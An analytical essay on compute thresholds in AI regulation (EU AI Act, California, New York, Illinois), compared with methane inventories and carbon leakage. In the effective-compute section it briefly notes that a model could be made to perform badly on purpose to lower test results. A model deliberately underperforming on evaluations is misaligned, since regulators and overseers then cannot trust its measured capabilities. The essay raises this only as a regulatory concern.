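The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose developers need T₀ FLOP today to train a model with a certain capability, and better methods divide that amount by g every year. After one year they need T₀/g, after two years T₀/g², and after t years:

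T(t) = T₀ / g^t

The table starts from the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Years later | Compute needed if g = 3 | Compute needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Three years later, a training run that once needed about a thousand A100 chips for a year would need about 37 at the slower rate and five at the faster one. The faster rate would also put the run below the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

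Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and did better than the original GPT-4 on most common tests. If the two had been equally good, that would be a 6.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or nearly threefold per year. The real gain was larger because V3 was the better model, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 months before its release, which lowers the yearly rate. One pair of models isn't enough to determine g, but it does show that the EU's compute threshold can rank models wrongly, since GPT-4 is above it and V3 is below it.

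### Why estimates of efficiency disagree

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 language models by date, compute and loss (how badly a model predicts text). It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a yearly gain of g = 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A threefold yearly gain is therefore close to the central estimate, and a sixfold gain is slightly above the range.

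Much of the disagreement is about what to include. A measure based on pre-training loss misses most of what developers do to a model afterwards, and Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that these later improvements can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. Suppose pre-training becomes three times as efficient each year for three years, a 27-fold gain, and better post-training multiplies that by eight. The total gain is 216-fold, the same as a sixfold gain every year. Two researchers studying the same models could correctly report annual gains of threefold and sixfold, depending on whether they counted post-training.

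Test scores capture those later improvements but bring other problems. A developer can raise its model's score by training it on material that resembles the test, which makes the model look more efficient than it is. Researchers also have to decide how much help to give the model, since its score may depend on whether the prompt includes worked examples or instructions to reason step by step.

The cleanest way to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency would be to train the same large model twice, once with old techniques and once with new ones. Erben and colleagues point out that this is prohibitively expensive at the size of the leading models. Experiments on small models are affordable, but some techniques work better on large ones, so the results may not carry over. Erben and colleagues add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. An average over ten years may therefore be a poor guide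 to the next two, the period that matters to a regulator setting a threshold.

### More models above the same threshold

More efficient algorithms let capable models fall below the threshold, but bigger training runs push more models above it. The training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. GPT-4 was the first model to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and during 2024 developers announced about two more such models every month.

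By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The count is more than a year old and partly guesswork. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for eight of the 33 and relies instead on the model's performance and how much hardware its developer owns. For several others it estimated compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

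Still, the list shows how far the frontier had moved. The largest model on it, xAI's Grok-3, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Of the 25 models with a compute figure, 19 took less than a tenth of that. Some of them, including GPT-4, had been among the most advanced models when they came out but no longer were by mid-2025.

The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows faster each year. Most developers use far less compute than the leader, so as the largest training run grows, the threshold takes in a more crowded part of the field. When the largest run uses 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP catches only models within a factor of ten of it. If the largest run grows 4.4-fold a year, the same threshold catches models within a factor of 44 after one year and nearly 200 after two.

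*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 (range 103 to 306) by the end of 2028. Projections by Erben and colleagues are even less certain, running from 25 to 2,007 models across three dates up to August 2026.

American states will face the same growth later, because their threshold is ten times higher. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, when the New York and Illinois acts take effect, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its more cautious scenario gives 10 models and its more aggressive one gives 80. The states' revenue condition will exempt some small developers from the heavier duties, but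 it will not reduce the number of models from large developers.

### Two corrections that point in opposite directions

To keep covering models of the same capability, a regulator has to lower the compute threshold as methods improve. With g = 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. If the goal is to cover only the leading models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. At 4.4-fold growth a year, it should reach 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP over the same three years. The two thresholds are then about 2,300 times apart, and keeping the limit at 10^25 FLOP serves neither goal well.

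The AI Act mostly supports raising the threshold. The Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving frontier. They also find it odd that the act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for an update. Better chips make each operation cheaper, so more developers can afford 10^25 of them, but they don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous.

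Heim and Koessler describe algorithmic efficiency as an argument for moving the threshold in either direction. As efficiency improves, a given capability requires less compute, which favours a lower threshold. But start-ups and universities can then reach that capability too, and a lower threshold would burden them with duties meant for large companies. Society may also adapt. A model that was alarming in 2023 may be tolerable in 2026 if defenders use AI to find and repair software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, or worse if attackers gain more than defenders.

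Models can stay dangerous after better ones overtake them, but lowering the threshold is an imprecise way to find the dangerous ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and many were probably old models trained with inefficient methods. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other powers to deal with small but capable models, such as the Commission's right to designate them individually.

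Both errors are drift rather than gaming. Developers look for better methods because compute is expensive, and would do so even without laws based on FLOP. The leading companies have mostly spent the savings on larger training runs, which puts them further above the threshold. China's intensity figure, by contrast, changed because officials changed its definition.

### Updating by date, effective compute or rank

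The simplest way to keep a threshold current is to publish a schedule. A law could divide the threshold by three every year to track a fixed level of capability, or multiply it by four or five to track the frontier. Developers would know the threshold years ahead, which matters because a large training run typically takes two to six months and planning it takes longer.

With a schedule, someone has to choose the rate in advance, and any error compounds each year. If legislators assume that efficiency improves sixfold a year and the true figure is threefold, the threshold is eight times too low after three years. A falling threshold would also catch old models that used a lot of compute inefficiently. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and was weaker than GPT-4, but it would be far above a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23. To avoid this, the law would have to apply the threshold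 in force when each model was trained.

Regulators could instead set the threshold in effective compute, so that a developer with better methods would reach it with fewer operations. This comes closest to measuring what the regulator cares about, but Heim and Koessler advise against it for now. A developer can measure effective compute only by testing the finished model. There is no agreed test, and a company could lower its result by making the model perform badly on purpose. Outsiders would also need to see details of the developer's methods, which are trade secrets.

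Heim and Koessler think effective compute suits companies' internal safety policies better, because companies have the data. They suggest it might one day work for regulators too, if researchers agreed on a standard basket of tests, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and others at Epoch AI and elsewhere, takes a step toward such a standard by using a statistical method to put many tests on one scale. Combining tests helps because most individual tests soon become too easy to be useful for tracking long-term progress.

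The third possibility is to rank models and regulate those at the top. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is about as many as a regulator could examine properly. They would start by raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and then review it twice a year. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission has not yet committed to any update.

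A similar rule would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the regulator's workload would hardly change. But a developer might not know whether its model was covered until it learned what its rivals were training. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold. For instance, a company that announced a record-size training run would raise the threshold for all models, including its own smaller ones.

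A threshold based on rank or on a fraction of the largest model's compute has a more basic problem, which it shares with carbon intensity targets. It is a ratio, so what it exempts can grow without limit. When Grok-3 was the largest model, a tenth of its compute was 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run grew 4.4-fold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. A developer just below it, using methods three times as efficient, would have a model with an effective compute of 6 × 10^26. That is more than Grok-3 had, so the rule would exempt a model stronger than the strongest one of the year before.

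### Exempt without trying

The AI laws set fixed compute thresholds rather than ratios, so they don't have the gap in China's intensity target. They have the reverse problem, because a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models as methods improve. The developers of those models benefit from avoiding the legal duties, but they would have made the same efficiency improvements anyway. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the compute that would have met the EU threshold, and there is no evidence that the threshold influenced this. There is also no documented case of another developer pursuing efficiency to escape a legal duty.

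The nearest equivalent to China's revision would be a change by the regulator. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, only two of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, would remain above it. The other 23 would be as capable as before. Dropping them may well be sensible, since many are old and better models have replaced them, but the Commission would need test results, not just a lower count of regulated models, to show that they are harmless.

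## Finding what the metric does not see: methane leaks and inference-time compute

An account can have a fixed limit and be calculated honestly, yet still leave out much of what it is supposed to count. For years, the official figures for methane emissions from the US oil and gas industry were too low because nobody had properly measured the largest leaks. AI laws have a similar omission. They count the computation used to build a model, but the finished model can solve much harder problems if its user gives it more time to reason or access to software tools.

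### How an inventory misses the biggest leaks

Natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it escapes from wells, tanks and pipes. To estimate how much, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) multiplies the number of each kind of component by an emission factor, the average amount that one such component emits. If wells had 5 million valves and each leaked an average of 2 kilograms a year, the EPA would record 10,000 tonnes a year. Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions*, explain that the EPA repeats this for dozens of kinds of source, using some component counts from the early 1990s.

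The method depends on an accurate average, which is hard to get when a few sites emit most of the gas. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 well sites leak 1 kilogram of methane an hour, while the other ten have a fault, such as an open hatch on a tank, and leak 200. The total is 2,990 kilograms an hour, two-thirds of it from the ten faulty sites. A team that measures 30 sites at random has a 74% chance of finding none of the ten. It would then estimate the total at 1,000 kilograms an hour, a third of the true figure. If it found one, it would estimate about 7,600, two and a half times the true figure.

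Small samples therefore usually give an estimate that is too low. Chance alone can't explain why official figures stay too low, however, because the occasional very high estimates would balance the low ones over many studies. Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, suggest why the estimates are biased low. Large leaks are difficult and dangerous to measure up close. Researchers also need a company's permission to enter a site, and companies with clean sites are probably more willing to give it. Workers may fix faults when they know a team is coming.

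Emission factors also give companies little reason to look for leaks. If two companies have the same equipment and use the same factors, they report the same emissions, even if one leaves its tank hatches open all year. A company that repairs its leaks does not lower its reported emissions.

### What researchers found from the air

Alvarez and colleagues avoided the problem by relying mainly on measurements taken downwind of whole sites, with little or no warning to the operators. These measurements include everything a site emits, whichever valve or tank it comes from. The researchers scaled them up to the whole country and checked them against aircraft measurements over nine producing areas. The two methods agreed within their margins of error.

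The University of Michigan's *Oil, gas methane emissions 60 percent higher than EPA reports* (2018) says the US oil and gas industry emitted an estimated 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, compared with 8.1 million in the EPA's inventory. At 28 tCO2e per tonne, the difference is about 137 million tCO2e. The article puts the industry's estimated losses at 2.3% of gas production, compared with the official 1.4%.

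Most of the missing gas seems to come from faults. Alvarez and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers flew over about 8,000 production sites with an infrared camera. They saw large plumes at about 4% of the sites, and nine-tenths of those plumes came from the hatches and vents of storage tanks. The two sources the EPA ranks as largest, gas-powered control devices and ordinary equipment leaks, never produced a plume large enough for the camera to detect. In *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions* (2017), Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues added up the expected emissions of every component in one Texas gas region and got only two-thirds of what site measurements showed. Some equipment releases a lot of gas by design, but less than a tenth as often as would be needed to explain the difference.

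The largest survey so far is Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues' *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (2024). They combined 15 aerial campaigns over six regions that produce 52% of America's onshore oil and 29% of its gas, and simulated the leaks too small to see from the air. On average 2.95% of the gas escaped, while LAist reports an EPA estimate of 1.01%. In 11 of the 15 campaigns, fewer than 2% of well sites caused most of the well-site emissions.

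Losses varied widely around the average, from 0.75% in one region to 9.63% in another, where companies were drilling rapidly for oil. Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher* reports that the results in the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado were similar to or lower than the EPA's. Multiplying every company's official figure by three would therefore be wrong. Leakage also did not necessarily rise between the two studies, since Alvarez and colleagues covered the whole country and Sherwin and colleagues covered only six regions.

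Researchers disagree about whether the inventory method is at fault. Alvarez and colleagues found that newer measurements of components barely changed the total for production sites, and concluded that such methods systematically miss abnormal conditions. Rutherford and colleagues kept the method but drew repeatedly at random from about 3,700 measurements, so that rare, large leaks appeared about as often as they should. They estimated that production sites emitted 6.6 million tonnes of methane in 2015, against the EPA's 3.6 million, which agreed well with the site measurements. The gap between the two estimates roughly equalled the emissions from the largest 5% of leaks. This is good evidence that a better sample can correct the inventory, although all the tank measurements came from a single study around one Texas city.

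Sometimes a reporting rule adds to the error. *Recent Advances Toward Transparent Methane Emissions Monitoring*, a 2022 review, notes that some heavy-oil sites that occasionally release methane report none, because companies only have to report emissions above a threshold.

### Flaring, venting and gas that moves out of sight

Oil wells often bring up gas that a company has no pipeline to carry away. The company can burn the gas in a flare or release it unburned, which is called venting. Burning a tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of CO2, while venting it counts as 28 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Flaring therefore does about a tenth as much harm to the climate, as long as the flame works.

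*Inefficient and unlit natural gas flares both emit large quantities of methane* (Plant et al., 2022) used aircraft measurements over American oilfields and found that flares destroyed about 91% of the methane sent to them, partly because some had gone out. The usual assumption is 98%. Each tonne of methane sent to a flare causes about 5 tCO2e of emissions at 91%, compared with about 3.3 tCO2e at 98%.

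A satellite can easily see a gas flare at night, but methane is invisible and was long very hard to detect from space. Calel and Mahdavi (2020) warned in *The unintended consequences of antiflaring policies* that companies under pressure to flare less might vent the gas instead. If a company vented 100 tonnes of methane that it used to flare, its visible flaring would fall to zero while its emissions rose from about 500 to 2,800 tCO2e.

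Inefficient flares and deliberate venting both release methane that is missing from the inventory, but only the venting happens because of a rule. To prove this, an investigator would have to show that venting rose after the rule took effect, preferably by comparison with similar fields that had no such rule. Calel and Mahdavi make a convincing case that the incentive exists, but it is much less certain how much methane operators have vented because of it.

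### Measuring instead of assuming

Airborne surveys miss many small leaks. The infrared camera could detect only plumes above about 3 to 10 kilograms an hour, which is two to seven times what an average production site emits. Since inventories tend to miss a few enormous leaks that airborne surveys can detect, a good estimate needs both.

The EU's methane regulation, adopted in 2024, combines them. Oil and gas companies must measure emissions from individual sources, compare the total with measurements of the whole site, and find and repair leaks. As adopted, the regulation requires importers to show from 2027 that foreign producers monitor their methane to an equivalent standard, which matters because the EU imports most of its oil and gas. Satellites could help check those claims, but they can fail. The Environmental Defense Fund's MethaneSAT, built to survey whole producing regions, launched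 in March 2024 and stopped responding in June 2025.

### Training a model to reason

An emission factor describes a type of equipment, but actual emissions depend on how operators run that equipment. Similarly, a compute threshold is based on how much compute a developer used to train a model, but what the model can do depends partly on how people use it. The effect of use mattered less when legislators drafted the AI Act. According to the article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers, pre-training then made up 90–99% of all training compute, and increasing it reliably produced better models.

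Since late 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning after pre-training, often using maths and programming problems. The model learns to split a problem into steps, check its work and start again after a mistake. It also learns to write much more before it answers, which takes more inference-time compute (computation done when someone uses the model).

The Epoch AI and DeepMind paper compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 at its "high" setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the most difficult problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, they scored 50% and 95%, so o1 made a tenth as many mistakes. The paper estimates that o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would barely have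 changed the scores.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute o1 took or confirmed that it started from GPT-4o, so both points are the writers' best guesses. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training o1 to reason, which the law counts, from the effect of its lengthy reasoning during the tests, which the law doesn't count.

DeepSeek has published more about its own reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero's score on a mathematics exam for talented American high-school students rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

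A small amount of training after pre-training can help even very small models. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. But the small models seem to lack the larger ones' ability to reason about many subjects, and reasoning training works best on a strong pre-trained model, so total compute remains a rough guide to which models could be dangerous.

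### GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than even GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth as much pre-training. In its illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training give about the same result as $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of newer post-training.

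These figures are rough and cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

Epoch AI also expected the fall to be temporary. Developers had been increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months, a pace they can sustain only while post-training is a small part of the total. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

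Even a temporary fall in training compute can matter if it takes models below a legal threshold. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Three times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is 6.3 × 10^25, so many leading models could have been above the EU's threshold but below the 10^26 that California, New York and Illinois use. A company that had trained one model above 10^26 would still be a frontier developer under California's law, but its best model might not count as a frontier model.

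### What the legal total includes

The European Commission bases its compute count on a recital of the AI Act that covers work intended to improve a model "prior to deployment". Its guidelines apply to the newer methods as follows.

| Source of capability | Counts towards the EU's 10^25 FLOP? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | yes | it contributes directly to the model's training |
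| Training a reward model to score the attempts | no | the Commission excludes auxiliary models |
| Using other models to create practice tasks and environments | unclear, probably yes | it adds to capabilities, but the guidelines don't mention it |
| Longer reasoning after release | no | it takes place after deployment |
| Web search, programming tools and other software | no | they add capability without training compute |

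Kimi K2, a Chinese model, is an example of the third row. Its developer used other models to produce whole training environments, including tools, tasks and rules for grading the results.

Tools can greatly improve a model's performance without changing the model. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is a program that gives the company's Claude models access to files, other software and databases, so they can work as programmers rather than only answer questions. Engineers call such surrounding software scaffolding. The Epoch AI and DeepMind paper also shows that OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools than without them, though its training compute is the same. Anyone with access to a model can write new scaffolding for it, including people unknown to its developer.

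Reinforcement learning counts toward the total, but the law weighs every operation equally, even when some add far more capability than others. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds reasoning training worth 10% of that, the total is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. The added training might improve the model as much as GPT-4o appears to have improved.

Another company could make the same improvement without taking on any of the developer's duties. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The extra training probably used under a tenth of the original compute for o1 and about a fifth for R1-Zero. A company could therefore download an ordinary model and turn it into a much stronger reasoning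 model without becoming its provider. The rule protects thousands of firms that make harmless adjustments, but it rests on the assumption that a modification that uses little compute changes the model only slightly.

### Why a count before release leaves out use

Users can use inference-time compute by letting a model write a long chain of reasoning, asking it the same question many times and keeping the best answer, or having a program explore many possible next steps and follow the most promising ones. All of these happen after the developer has calculated the model's total training compute.

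Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, so running it takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A short answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 4 × 10^15 FLOP, and 50 such attempts take about 2 × 10^17. Training compute is the same in all three cases, though the model may solve problems with 50 long attempts that it never would with one short answer.

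A regulator could add the compute from everyone's use to the model's total, but the result would mostly measure popularity. If 100 million people each received one long answer a day, the model would use another 10^25 FLOP in under a month, even if every request were harmless. An attacker who used 2 × 10^17 FLOP to plan a serious crime would not noticeably change the total. The total would also be known too late for a rule meant to apply from the day of release.

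Regulators would do better to look at how much compute a model can use on one answer. A developer that sells access through its own servers could report the maximum in advance. But it could raise that maximum a week later, and it can't limit how much compute people use once they have downloaded the model. A regulator would also need a way to convert inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute, and the right conversion may depend on the task. An extra hour of reasoning may help a lot with a proof that a program can check, but hardly at all with a question about an obscure fact that the model never learned.

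Erben and colleagues would leave inference compute out of thresholds for developers because users choose these techniques, although they think a combined figure could be useful in some contexts. Their reason is convincing for scaffolding that third parties write, but much less convincing for o1's "high" setting, which OpenAI designed and sold.

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) suggest the number of users as an alternative threshold, arguing that it is simpler to measure than compute and much harder to game. The paper comes from a think tank, and the project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft. A user count would cover a popular model however it became capable. But it measures how many people a failure could reach, so an attacker with a powerful model and plenty of inference compute would still count as one user.

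The methane researchers stopped adding up emissions from individual components and measured the whole site instead. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to test the finished system with its tools and a generous amount of reasoning time. The Epoch AI and DeepMind researchers also recommend using tests alongside compute. Such a test could measure the combined effect of training, reasoning and tools without separating them, just as a sensor downwind can measure a site's emissions without identifying the leaking valve. Someone would still have to choose the tools and the time limit, and a user might later find better ones.

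### Whether the thresholds caused the shift

Developers had strong commercial reasons to change their methods. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to the high returns from post-training, the time a larger run would have needed and pressure from competitors. It adds that OpenAI may have wanted a model that was cheaper to run. It doesn't mention regulation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic and saw this as "a big disaster". Meyers and colleagues likewise attribute the wider move away from scale alone to cost and the need to stand out from competitors.

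OpenAI would probably have gained little legally from changing its training method. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. At that price, the $22 million in Epoch AI's illustration would buy about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU's threshold. The $202 million for the older method would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the change would take a model from above California's threshold to below it. But California had not yet passed its law when GPT-5 came out. These prices are too rough to establish how much compute GPT-5's training used, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI changed methods to avoid regulation.

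Developers may try to avoid compute thresholds in future. Erben and colleagues argue that thresholds push developers towards methods that use less compute, and that every definition of training compute rewards designs that "comply technically" while defeating its purpose. Meyers and colleagues also think that companies might put resources into gaming the thresholds. Neither group names a developer that has done so, and there is no public evidence that any developer has moved computation from training to inference because of a law.

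### How the gap compares with methane

The AI laws have the same kind of gap as the methane inventory, since none of them counts what reasoning time and tools add after release. The AI gap is easier to see because developers advertise longer reasoning and better tools, whereas oil companies often don't know about their leaks.

A developer could gain by stopping training just below a threshold and selling a more expensive reasoning setting. But it would pay for the extra computation with every answer, so the strategy would become costly if many people used the model.

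So far the gap has caused drift rather than gaming, because developers adopted these methods for commercial reasons. Gaming would be more like venting gas in response to a limit on flaring. For example, a developer might cancel a planned training run shortly after a threshold took effect and make up the difference with unusually heavy inference. Nobody has documented such a case, and most developers publish too little about their training for an outsider to recognise one.

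## Following activity that moves out of reach: carbon leakage and unregulated developers

A government can track all the emissions inside its borders and still achieve little if the polluting activity moves abroad. Economists call it carbon leakage when cutting emissions within a rule's reach causes them to rise outside it. AI developers might respond to a law similarly, by training in another country or leaving the work to companies the law exempts. One chip maker has already redesigned its products to fit under an American limit.

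### How emissions move

Economists measure leakage as a ratio:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside ÷ cut in emissions inside

Suppose a group of countries taxes carbon and cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes a year. If emissions elsewhere rise by 2 million tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20%, and global emissions fall by 8 million tonnes. At a rate above 100%, the tax would raise global emissions, which could happen if production moved to much dirtier factories. Researchers have to estimate both the cut and the rise, because each is relative to what would have happened without the tax.

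The best-known cause of leakage is relocation. A steel mill that pays for its carbon loses orders to one that doesn't, or its owner builds the next mill abroad. Emissions can also leak through fuel prices without any factory moving. If Europeans burn less oil and coal, world prices fall and people elsewhere buy more.

Protecting forests can move logging in the same way. Vietnam restricted logging in the 1990s and its forests grew back, but it also imported more timber. The geographers Patrick Meyfroidt and Eric Lambin estimated in 2009 that logging in other countries offset about 39% of the regrowth between 1987 and 2006.

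Resource shuffling lowers a state's reported emissions by changing who buys electricity, without changing how it is generated. California's carbon market covers emissions from the power the state imports. Suppose a coal plant in Utah sells California a million megawatt-hours a year, emitting a tonne of CO2 for each, while a dam in Oregon sells the same amount to Utah. If the two sellers swap customers, California's reported emissions fall by a million tonnes a year, though the plant burns as much coal as before. California bans resource shuffling but also lists many transactions that do not count as shuffling, and critics such as the energy researcher Danny Cullenward have argued that the list allows much of what the ban was meant to prevent.

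Motives are hard to establish here too. In 2013 the utility Southern California Edison sold its share of Four Corners, a coal plant in New Mexico, to an Arizona utility. The sale removed coal power from California's account, but a 2006 state law had already barred Edison from making long-term investments in the plant.

### Why the forecasts were higher than the findings

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Without border protection, leakage was typically 5–25% and averaged 14%. With a charge on the carbon in imports, it averaged 6%. Leakage was lower when more countries joined the policy and higher when the target was stricter. No estimate came close to 100%, so most of the emissions cut was real in every model.

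Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked for leakage from the EU's carbon market after the fact and found no evidence of it with any of four measures of how strict the policy was. Their paper, *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, examined the carbon embodied in traded goods, meaning the emissions from making them.

Multinational companies should be the quickest to move, since they already have factories elsewhere. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used such companies' own reports of where they emitted from 2007 to 2014, and found no sign that the EU's scheme had pushed emissions out of Europe.

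The models and the later studies mostly describe different policies. Many models assumed a stricter policy with less protection for industry. During the scheme's first decade, there were too many allowances and the price was low. Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis (2024) explain in *A positive trade-off* that the EU also gives free allowances to industries it considers likely to leave. A mill that closes loses its free allowances, which gives it a reason to stay.

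The models also include leakage through fuel prices. A study comparing companies or trade flows would probably miss this, because a lower world oil price affects everyone. Steel mills last for decades, so a few years of data may also miss an owner's decision to build the next one in Turkey. The studies are good evidence that a low carbon price with generous exemptions did not drive industry away, but allowances have become much more expensive since 2018, and the EU is now withdrawing the free ones.

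### How the border charge works

The EU is replacing free allowances with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers who bring in 50 tonnes or more of these goods a year must declare the emissions from making them and hand in a certificate for each tonne owed, according to ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets. The certificate price follows the average at the EU's own allowance auctions, so that importers and European producers pay about the same for a tonne of emissions, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. The price was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026.

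European mills still receive some free allowances, so importers get a matching deduction:

charge = certificate price × (emissions − deduction)

Shanghai Metals Market's *What does CBAM add to a tonne of steel?* gives a benchmark of 1.370 tonnes of CO2e for a tonne of hot-rolled steel from a blast furnace. Importers can deduct 97.5% of that benchmark from their steel's emissions in 2026 and none of it in 2034. If making a tonne of steel emitted 2 tonnes of CO2e, the importer would owe certificates for 2 − 1.34 = 0.66 tonnes in 2026, or about €55 at the third-quarter price of roughly €82. In 2034 the importer would owe €165 at the same price.

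Importers without verified emissions figures from the mill must use a default value for the country, plus a mark-up of 10% in 2026 and 30% from 2028. Shanghai Metals Market calculates that these values make the charge on a tonne of hot-rolled steel about €80 for Japan, €179 for China and €278 for India. A low-emission Indian mill therefore has a strong reason to measure its emissions. But verification costs money, and *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) estimates that a Chinese company exporting less than 550 tonnes of flat steel in 2026 may be better off accepting the default.

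### The first year

The charge took full effect in January 2026, but nobody has paid it yet. Certificates go on sale in February 2027, and importers must hand in the first ones by 30 September that year.

EU steel imports have fallen, though the carbon charge may not be the main reason. The EU imported 17.6% less flat and long steel in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier (Silva, 2026, *EU’s flats and longs imports fall in January-September 2026*). Imports of finished steel fell only 3% in the first half, according to European steel association figures in SteelOrbis' *EUROFER*. If the two figures are comparable, most of the decline came after June, when the EU's old steel quotas were due to expire. The replacement system cuts the quotas by about 47% and doubles the duty on imports above them to 50%, according to SteelOrbis' *Ecomondo 2026*.

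Buyers also seem to have stocked up beforehand. Imports made up a record 37% of the steel used in the EU in the last quarter of 2025, then fell to 23% in the first quarter of 2026. Buyers did not obviously switch to cleaner suppliers either. In the first half of 2026, imports from China rose by 40%, while imports from Turkey, which makes most of its steel from scrap in electric furnaces, fell by 16%.

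None of these figures measures leakage, because they show what crossed the border, not how emissions changed abroad. This year there has been more evidence about avoidance. In Down To Earth's *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, the director of an Indian steel company said that some small European customers had stopped buying his steel and were importing finished goods instead, which the charge doesn't cover. He is only one exporter and has an interest in the matter, but legislators had the same worry. *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (Shah and Meijer, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 they agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028, compared with about 180 in the Commission's original proposal. The deal still needs formal approval.

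According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*, the deal would also make online sellers pay on every sale of covered goods from July 2028, so that they cannot split a large delivery into small, exempt parcels.

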